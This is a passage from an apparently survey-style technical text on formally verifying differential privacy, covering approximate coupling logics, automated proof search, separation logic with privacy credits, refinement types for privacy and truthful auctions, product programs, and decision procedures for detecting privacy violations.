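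Later in 2016, Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues extended the logic to three more kinds of argument in *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy*. The first covers programs that are private only if their noise is not too large. An example is Propose-Test-Release, which sometimes publishes an exact answer f(d). The program computes how many people's data would have to change before f gave a different answer. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this number and publishes f(d) only if the noisy number exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε + 1, which is about 14.8 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Otherwise it returns a default value.

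Making the noisy distances equal adds ε to the privacy loss, and both runs then take the same branch. If the noise is below ln(1/δ)/ε, the program publishes f(d) only when the true distance is more than 1, which means f has the same value on every adjacent database. The noise exceeds that limit with probability at most δ. A new rule, which follows a pattern from cryptographic proofs, makes it possible to prove privacy assuming the noise is small and then add the probability that it is not to δ. A separate logic for single runs, aHL, bounds that probability.

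The second extension is advanced composition, a theorem that gives a smaller total ε for long computations in exchange for a larger δ. For n steps with parameters (ε, δ) and any ω > 0, the totals are

ε* = √(2n ln(1/ω)) · ε + nε(exp(ε) − 1) and δ* = nδ + ω.

With 1,000 steps of ε = 0.01 and ω = 10⁻⁶, ε* is about 1.76, whereas simple addition gives 10. The original theorem applies to private steps, but a step in a coupling proof may preserve a relation other than equality. Barthe and colleagues noticed that the two witnesses of an approximate coupling behave like the outputs of a private program on two adjacent inputs, so they could apply the theorem to the witnesses and obtain a loop rule for any invariant.

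The third extension covers analysts who choose each query after seeing earlier results. If the published results are equal in both runs, the analyst's next query has the same distribution in both, so a coupling can make the queries equal without increasing the privacy loss.

All three appear in the proof of a Sparse Vector variant that reports up to M queries whose answers lie between two thresholds, a and b. A shift by 1 is not enough here because the coupled noise on the thresholds makes the second run's interval smaller by 1 at each end, so moving an answer up to clear the lower end may push it past the upper end. A new interval coupling instead matches all the answers inside the first run's interval with answers inside the second's. It adds little privacy loss only if the intervals are wide. For ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and M = 10, the theorem requires a and b to be about 5,270 apart, so it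 is useful only for queries with large answers. EasyCrypt checked the proof.

### Finding the couplings automatically

In these proofs, a person chose every coupling and loop invariant. Albarghouthi and Hsu automated both choices for programs with δ = 0. The user supplies the program, the adjacency relation and the bound to prove. Their tool then searches for a strategy, a rule that selects a coupling for each random draw based on the current state of both runs.

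The tool restricts the search to known kinds of coupling, mainly shifts and equal noise. This leaves a few unknowns, such as the size of a shift and the condition for using it. The tool first finds values that work for runs with a small number of loop iterations. It then uses SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas automatically, to try to find invariants that prove these values work for runs of any length. If this fails, it searches again with more iterations.

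A choice coupling, which adapts an idea of Zhang and Kifer, handles Sparse Vector. It shifts the second run's answer if the first run's answer is above the threshold and uses equal noise otherwise. This is valid if the two cases never match different first-run values with the same second-run value. One such coupling can replace the separate proofs for each output.

| Program | Bound | Search (seconds) | Verification (seconds) |
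|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sum | ε | 0.4 | 12 |
| Noisy running sums | ε | 1.1 | 14 |
| Running sums in chunks | 2ε | 579.2 | 255 |
| Report Noisy Max | ε | 1.5 | 22 |
| Exponential mechanism (loop) | ε | 5.0 | 22 |
| Above Threshold | ε | 7.3 | 27 |
| First N queries above threshold | ε | 31.3 | 580 |
| Above Threshold with fresh noisy answer | ε | 3.2 | 4 |
| First N queries with fresh noisy answers | ε | 1,378.9 | 5 |

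The tool proved the expected bound for all nine programs, and the slowest took about 23 minutes on a desktop computer. In the last program, the choice coupling made the invariant simple to verify, but finding the coupling took longer. The programs are all short. The tool can find only proofs that fit its built-in couplings and invariant templates, so a program may be private even if the tool finds no proof.

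### Privacy cost as a resource

apRHL works on simple programs with assignments and loops. Software libraries for differential privacy also pass functions to other functions and store data that changes between calls. Separation logic suits such code, because it treats each piece of memory as a resource that one part of a proof can own while other parts leave it alone. *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (2025) introduced Approxis, a separation logic for approximate equivalence between randomized programs. Approxis can account for δ but not for ε.

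Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*, added ε in a logic called Clutch-DP. It represents the privacy budget as credits that a proof can divide, store and consume. The proof for Above Threshold uses half of the credits to shift the threshold and keeps the other half for the next query. If that query's answer reaches the threshold, the remaining credits are consumed. Otherwise, a rule based on the choice coupling returns all of them for the following query. The proof does not need to fix an output or a list of queries in advance, so it also covers analysts who choose their queries one by one.

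Other proofs can then use this result without referring to the program's code. Haselwarter and colleagues used it to verify Sparse Vector and a program that computes a private average. They also verified a privacy filter, which keeps the remaining budget in a variable and runs a computation only if enough is left. Another case study is a cache that stores noisy answers. Repeating a query uses no more of the privacy budget, so a list with k distinct queries uses kε if each distinct query uses ε.

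The Clutch-DP team found an error in EasyCrypt's rule for Laplace noise, which a user's proof for Report Noisy Max had accidentally relied on. EasyCrypt's apRHL rules are assumed to be sound, whereas Clutch-DP's rules and case studies were both checked in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq).

Clutch-DP has no rules yet for Gaussian noise, and it does not support advanced composition, which the 2016 extension of apRHL does support. The verified programs are models written in a small research language. The artifact for *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* includes runnable OCaml versions of some of them, but no formal proof connects these versions to the models.

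## How much can types, ordinary Hoare logic and decision procedures automate?

A proof in apRHL usually needs human guidance, and the software that checks it must support a specialized logic. Barthe and his co-authors also developed two methods that rely on more common tools. HOARe² builds the privacy argument into a program's types, and the product-program method reduces it to a proof in ordinary Hoare logic. Researchers later studied which programs a computer can prove private or not private without human help.

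### Types that compare two runs

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, presented HOARe², a type system for functional programs. A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, as in "a whole number greater than zero". In HOARe² the condition can refer to a value in both runs. For example, the type

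{x : ℕ | |x⟨1⟩ − x⟨2⟩| ≤ 1}

describes a whole number that differs by at most 1 between the runs, such as a count of patients on two adjacent databases.

The result of a randomized computation has a type of the form M(ε, δ)[T]. Two output distributions fit this type if they have an (ε, δ)-approximate coupling for the relation that T describes. A private function from databases to results therefore has the type

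{d : DB | d⟨1⟩ adjacent to d⟨2⟩} → M(ε, δ)[{y : R | y⟨1⟩ = y⟨2⟩}].

As in the apRHL judgment for privacy, the two runs receive adjacent databases, and the coupling makes their outputs equal.

To run one randomized step after another, a program uses an operation called bind. Its type is

M(ε, δ)[T] → (T → M(ε′, δ′)[U]) → M(ε + ε′, δ + δ′)[U].

The first argument of bind is a randomized computation, and the second is a function that takes its result and performs the next step. The type of bind is the composition theorem, so the type checker applies the theorem whenever a program uses bind. For two noisy counts with ε = 0.5 each, it derives the type M(1, 0).

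With bind, the reasoning about probabilities and exponentials happens once, in the proof that the type system is sound. Barthe and colleagues checked this proof in Coq, assuming axioms about probabilities and approximate couplings. For each program, the SMT solver receives only conditions on ordinary values, such as |x⟨1⟩ − x⟨2⟩| ≤ 1. If the types instead defined privacy directly, by requiring the ε-distance between the two output distributions to be at most δ, the solver would have to reason about probabilities and exponentials, which it often cannot do.

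Some earlier refinement type systems let a function have any return type, even one with a false condition, on inputs for which it never returns. HOARe² allows conditions on functions themselves, and Barthe and colleagues showed that naively combining these two features can give a false type to a program that does return a value. HOARe² avoids this by giving a separate type to computations that may not terminate.

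### Truthful auctions and games

HOARe² also applies to mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions and games whose participants may lie to get a better outcome. An auction is truthful if no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. Truthfulness is a relational property because it compares a run of the auction with an honest bid to a run with a different bid.

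In a fixed-price auction for a digital good, the seller sets a price p in advance, and everyone who bids more than p gets a copy for p. A bidder who values the item at v and bids b has the utility

    if b > p then v − p else 0

HOARe² gives this program the type

{b : ℝ | b⟨1⟩ = v} → {p : ℝ | p⟨1⟩ = p⟨2⟩} → {u : ℝ | u⟨1⟩ ≥ u⟨2⟩}.

The bid is honest in the first run and arbitrary in the second, while the price is the same in both. The type guarantees that the honest bid does at least as well. With v = 10, for example:

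| Price | Honest bid | Other bid | Utility of honest bid | Utility of other bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the two runs take different branches, which HOARe² allows. The solver must then show that v − p ≥ 0 if only the honest bid wins and that v − p ≤ 0 if only the other bid wins. Both follow from comparing v with p. If winners paid their own bids instead, the check would fail, because at a price of 7 an honest bid of 10 would have utility 0 and a bid of 8 would have utility 2.

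A price fixed in advance may bring in little revenue. The random sampling auction splits the bidders into two random groups, calculates the price that would earn the most from each group, and charges it to the other group. A bid therefore never affects the bidder's own price. The type checker verifies that bidding truthfully is best for every outcome of the coin tosses, so it also gives the highest expected utility.

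A third example uses differential privacy in an aggregative game, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and on a signal that summarizes everyone's actions. Players tell a mediator which action they would prefer for each possible signal. For each candidate signal, the mediator computes the signal those preferred actions would produce and adds Laplace noise to it. It then looks for a candidate close to its noisy result and recommends the actions players prefer for that signal.

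Barthe and colleagues verified that honest reporting and following the recommendation form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by more than a small amount α by deviating alone. Privacy limits what a player can gain by influencing the mediator's choice. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the choice is (ε, 0)-differentially private, a false report can raise the expected payoff through that choice by at most exp(ε) − 1, or about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. The noise must also be small, because the recommended actions are good only if the chosen signal is close to the real one. The proof therefore uses a second type for Laplace noise, which bounds the noise and adds the probability of exceeding the bound to δ.

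### DFuzz and the solver times

Reed and Pierce's type system, implemented in the language Fuzz, requires every sensitivity to be a fixed number. This is a problem for programs whose privacy loss depends on their input. One example, from the 2016 survey by Barthe and colleagues, is a program that takes a list of cutoff values and publishes a noisy count for each. With i cutoffs, the program is (iε, 0)-differentially private, but Fuzz can derive only an infinite bound. DFuzz, a 2013 extension of Fuzz, can derive iε because its types can depend on sizes such as the length of a list.

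HOARe² can express the same guarantees as DFuzz. Barthe and colleagues translated DFuzz types into refinement types that require the distance between two outputs to be at most the sensitivity times the distance between the inputs. They proved that well-typed DFuzz programs remain well-typed after translation, provided the programs always terminate and their random values are real numbers.

The HOARe² type checker verified 12 programs, and the only help it needed was type annotations on the top-level functions. Six of them show the range:

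| Program | Lines | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price auction | 10 | 0.90 |
| Histogram | 25 | 2.66 |
| Noisy sum | 55 | 3.64 |
| Binary counter | 95 | 18.56 |
| DualQuery | 128 | 27.71 |
| Summarization | 471 | 238.42 |

The binary counter is an alternative to publishing running sums in chunks. It adds noise to the sum of the whole list, then to the sums of its two halves, and so on down to single entries. In a list of 1,024 entries, each entry contributes to 11 noisy sums, so the privacy bound is 11ε if one entry can change by at most 1. Every running sum can be computed by adding at most 10 of these noisy values.

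DualQuery builds a synthetic database that answers a large set of queries accurately, adding one record in each of t rounds. In each round, it uses the Exponential mechanism to draw s queries on which the synthetic data is still inaccurate. A query's score in round i has sensitivity i, so each draw adds at most tε to the privacy loss, and the s·t draws add at most s·t²·ε in total.

Barthe, Farina and colleagues later used relational refinement types in PrivInfer, a framework for private machine learning with Bayesian inference (*Differentially Private Bayesian Programming*, 2016).

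### One program in place of two

In *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) turn a randomized program into a product program that simulates two runs side by side and contains no randomness. Ordinary Hoare logic is then enough for the proof, without special types or a relational logic.

The earlier PARTIALSUM program, which adds up a list a and releases the total with noise, shows how this works. For b = 1, where adjacent lists differ in one entry by at most 1, its product program is:

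    1  cost ← 0
    2  total1 ← 0; total2 ← 0
    3  i1 ← 0; i2 ← 0
    4  assert (i1 < length(a1)) = (i2 < length(a2))
    5  while i1 < length(a1):
    6      total1 ← total1 + a1[i1]; total2 ← total2 + a2[i2]
    7      i1 ← i1 + 1; i2 ← i2 + 1
    8      assert (i1 < length(a1)) = (i2 < length(a2))
    9  choose any value w; x1 ← w; x2 ← w
    10 cost ← cost + ε · |total1 − total2|

Every variable now has two copies. The assertions ensure that both runs continue or leave the loop together. Lines 9 and 10 replace the Laplace noise with its specification, which makes the two noisy values equal and adds the privacy loss to the variable `cost`. For the lists [3, 5, 2] and [3, 6, 2] with ε = 0.5, the totals are 10 and 11, so `cost` ends at 0.5.

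In general, the product program has one variable for ε and one for δ, here called cost_ε and cost_δ. The original program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its product program satisfies the Hoare triple with

- precondition: the inputs are adjacent, and cost_ε = cost_δ = 0;
- postcondition: the outputs are equal, cost_ε ≤ ε and cost_δ ≤ δ.

Because the privacy loss is now an ordinary variable, loop invariants can refer to it. This helps with running sums in chunks, for which CertiPriv needed a special loop rule. The main part of the new invariant has three cases:

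- If the unread parts of the two lists still differ, cost_ε is 0.
- If the sums of the current chunk differ, the runs have already passed the entry that differs, and cost_ε is at most ε.
- If the unread parts are the same, cost_ε is at most 2ε.

The standard loop rule of Hoare logic then gives the bound 2ε. Barthe and colleagues also verified MWEM, which builds a synthetic database over T rounds. Each round uses the Exponential mechanism to select a query that the synthetic data answers badly, then gets a noisy answer from the real data, which gives a bound of 2Tε. MWEM had the longest proof, at about 50 lines in EasyCrypt.

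Their third verified example was Propose-Test-Release, which publishes an exact answer only if a noisy test indicates that the answer is the same on all adjacent databases. EasyCrypt checked the Hoare-logic proof but took the specifications of the random steps as axioms, and one of these is wrong as printed. According to the axiom, Laplace noise of scale 1/ε exceeds a threshold of ln(2/δ)/(2ε) with probability at most δ. For continuous noise, the actual probability is √(δ/2). If ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 7.3, and the noise exceeds it with probability 0.0007, about 700 times δ. The program can therefore publish answers it should withhold, with a probability far higher than the theorem allows. The correct threshold is ln(1/δ)/ε, as in the 2016 coupling proof.

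The product-program method handles every proof that uses only the core rules of apRHL. It does not fully handle the vertex cover algorithm, which samples from its own distribution rather than using a standard mechanism. Barthe and colleagues could specify these samplings and verify the product program, but they had not extended their soundness theorem to cover them. The method also requires that programs terminate and that loop conditions not depend on random values.

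### Effort and expressiveness

The survey compares linear types, apRHL and HOARe², and mentions product programs as a further development. The approaches differ in what they can prove and in how much work they leave to the user:

| Approach | Can handle δ above zero | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz and DFuzz | No | Types with sensitivities |
| HOARe² | Yes | Types of the top-level functions |
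| Product programs | Yes | Loop invariants and a Hoare-logic proof |
| apRHL | Yes | Loop invariants and a relational proof |

Fuzz and DFuzz need little effort from the user, but they cannot verify Propose-Test-Release or the 2ε bound for running sums in chunks. HOARe² is also largely automatic and covers more programs, although its types can be complicated to write. The product-program method leaves more of the proof to the user, but it works with any existing tool for Hoare logic.

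In HOARe² and the product-program method, the standard specification of Laplace noise always makes the two noisy values equal. Proving the bound of ε for Above Threshold requires shifted couplings, so this specification cannot prove it. When the survey appeared in January 2016, none of the approaches it compared supported advanced composition, and they had mostly neglected accuracy.

### What a computer can decide

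A type checker may reject a program that is private, whereas a decision procedure always gives the correct answer. Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2019), in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs*, proved that no decision procedure exists for all programs, even if the programs have only one Boolean input and one Boolean output.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is differentially private, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. For any computation that takes no input, we can build a program that runs it and then prints a secret bit. If the computation halts, the program reveals the bit and is not private for any finite ε with δ below 1. If it never halts, the program prints nothing and is private.

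The same paper defines a restricted class of programs for which differential privacy is decidable. These programs have finitely many possible inputs and outputs and can use Laplace noise. The decision procedure either proves that a program is private for every value of ε or finds a counterexample, including when δ is above zero. It translates the question into a formula about real numbers and exponentials that an algorithm can decide.

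For a simple example, suppose the true answer is 0 or 1, and a program adds continuous Laplace noise of scale 1/ε and reports whether the result is at least 1. Write z for exp(ε). The probability of "yes" is 1/2 if the answer is 1 and 1/(2z) if it is 0. One of the conditions for (ε, 0)-differential privacy concerns the output "no":

1 − 1/(2z) ≤ z · 1/2.

Multiplying by 2z and rearranging gives (z − 1)² ≥ 0, which is true for every z. The other three conditions are also true whenever z ≥ 1, so the program is private for every positive ε.

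Because of the restriction to finite inputs, a result for a program such as Above Threshold with three queries and answers from 0 to 10 does not cover four queries or larger answers, whereas a coupling proof covers lists of any length. Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2021) studied programs without this restriction in *On Linear Time Decidability of Differential Privacy for Programs with Unbounded Inputs*.

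### Gaussian noise

The decision procedure does not extend to Gaussian noise, because the probability that such noise stays below a given value has no closed form. Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues calculate these probabilities numerically, with guaranteed error bounds, in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025). Their tool, DiPApprox, handles loop-free programs with finitely many inputs and outputs, and checks one value of ε at a time.

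The probability of each output is a sum of integrals, one for each path through the program. DiPApprox cuts off the extreme tails of the noise and adds a bound on the probability left out. For example, Gaussian noise is more than six standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 2 · exp(−18), or about 0.00000003. This gives an interval that is certain to contain the true probability. If the intervals are narrow enough to settle the privacy inequality, the tool reports the program as private or not private. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the user can ask for more precision.

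More precision does not help if the two sides of the inequality are exactly equal. They are equal in the Laplace example above when δ = 0, because the probability of "yes" is 1/2 for one input and exp(−ε)/2 for the other. For any given program and ε, the two sides can be equal for only finitely many values of δ, so Bhusal and colleagues call the problem "almost decidable".

Two shortcuts make DiPApprox's calculation practical. It checks only the set of outputs that are more than exp(ε) times as likely on the first input as on the second. With 10 possible outputs, this means checking one set instead of 1,024. It also separates integrals that do not depend on each other. In the Gaussian version of Above Threshold, each query's noise is independent of the others once the noisy threshold is fixed, so the tool needs at most three nested integrals, however many queries there are. DiPApprox verified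 Gaussian versions of Sparse Vector and Noisy Max and confirmed that some insecure versions of Sparse Vector are not private.

### Searching for violations

*SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić, 2026) analyses a program's code to search for a formal proof that the program is not private. Testing tools can also find violations, but they run the program many times and reach a statistical conclusion. SuperDP works for discrete and continuous noise, but only for δ = 0.

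SuperDP looks for two adjacent inputs and a function f that assigns a non-negative number to each output, such that

E₁[f] > exp(ε) · E₂[f],

where E₁[f] and E₂[f] are the expected values of f on the two inputs. If a program is (ε, 0)-differentially private, the limit of exp(ε) on its output probabilities also applies to these expected values, so no such f exists. Conversely, if some set of outputs violates privacy, the function that is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere satisfies the inequality.

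Randomized response, a survey method for sensitive questions, is a simple example. Each student is asked whether they cheated and tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or to give a random yes or no. A student who cheated then answers "yes" with probability 0.75, and one who did not with probability 0.25. If f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", its expected value is three times as large for a student who cheated. The method therefore cannot be ε-differentially private for any ε below ln 3 (about 1.10), and it is private for ε = ln 3.

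Exact expected values are often hard to calculate, especially for programs with loops, so SuperDP searches for a lower bound on E₁[f] and an upper bound on E₂[f], together with the inputs and f. For an upper bound, it assigns each program state a number that does not increase on average at any step and is at least f at the end. The number at the start is then an upper bound on the expected value of f. For a lower bound, the number must not decrease on average and must be at most f at the end.

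The resulting bound on ε can be weaker than the best possible one. For a count with Laplace noise of scale 1, Chatterjee and colleagues use the function f(q) = 2q² + 393.92q⁴. Its expected value is about 22,093 if the true count is 1.5 and 54,402 if it is 2.5. The ratio of about 2.46 rules out every ε below 0.90, although the program is not private for any ε below 1. A function that is 1 for outputs above 2.5 and 0 elsewhere would give a ratio of exactly e, which rules out every ε below 1.
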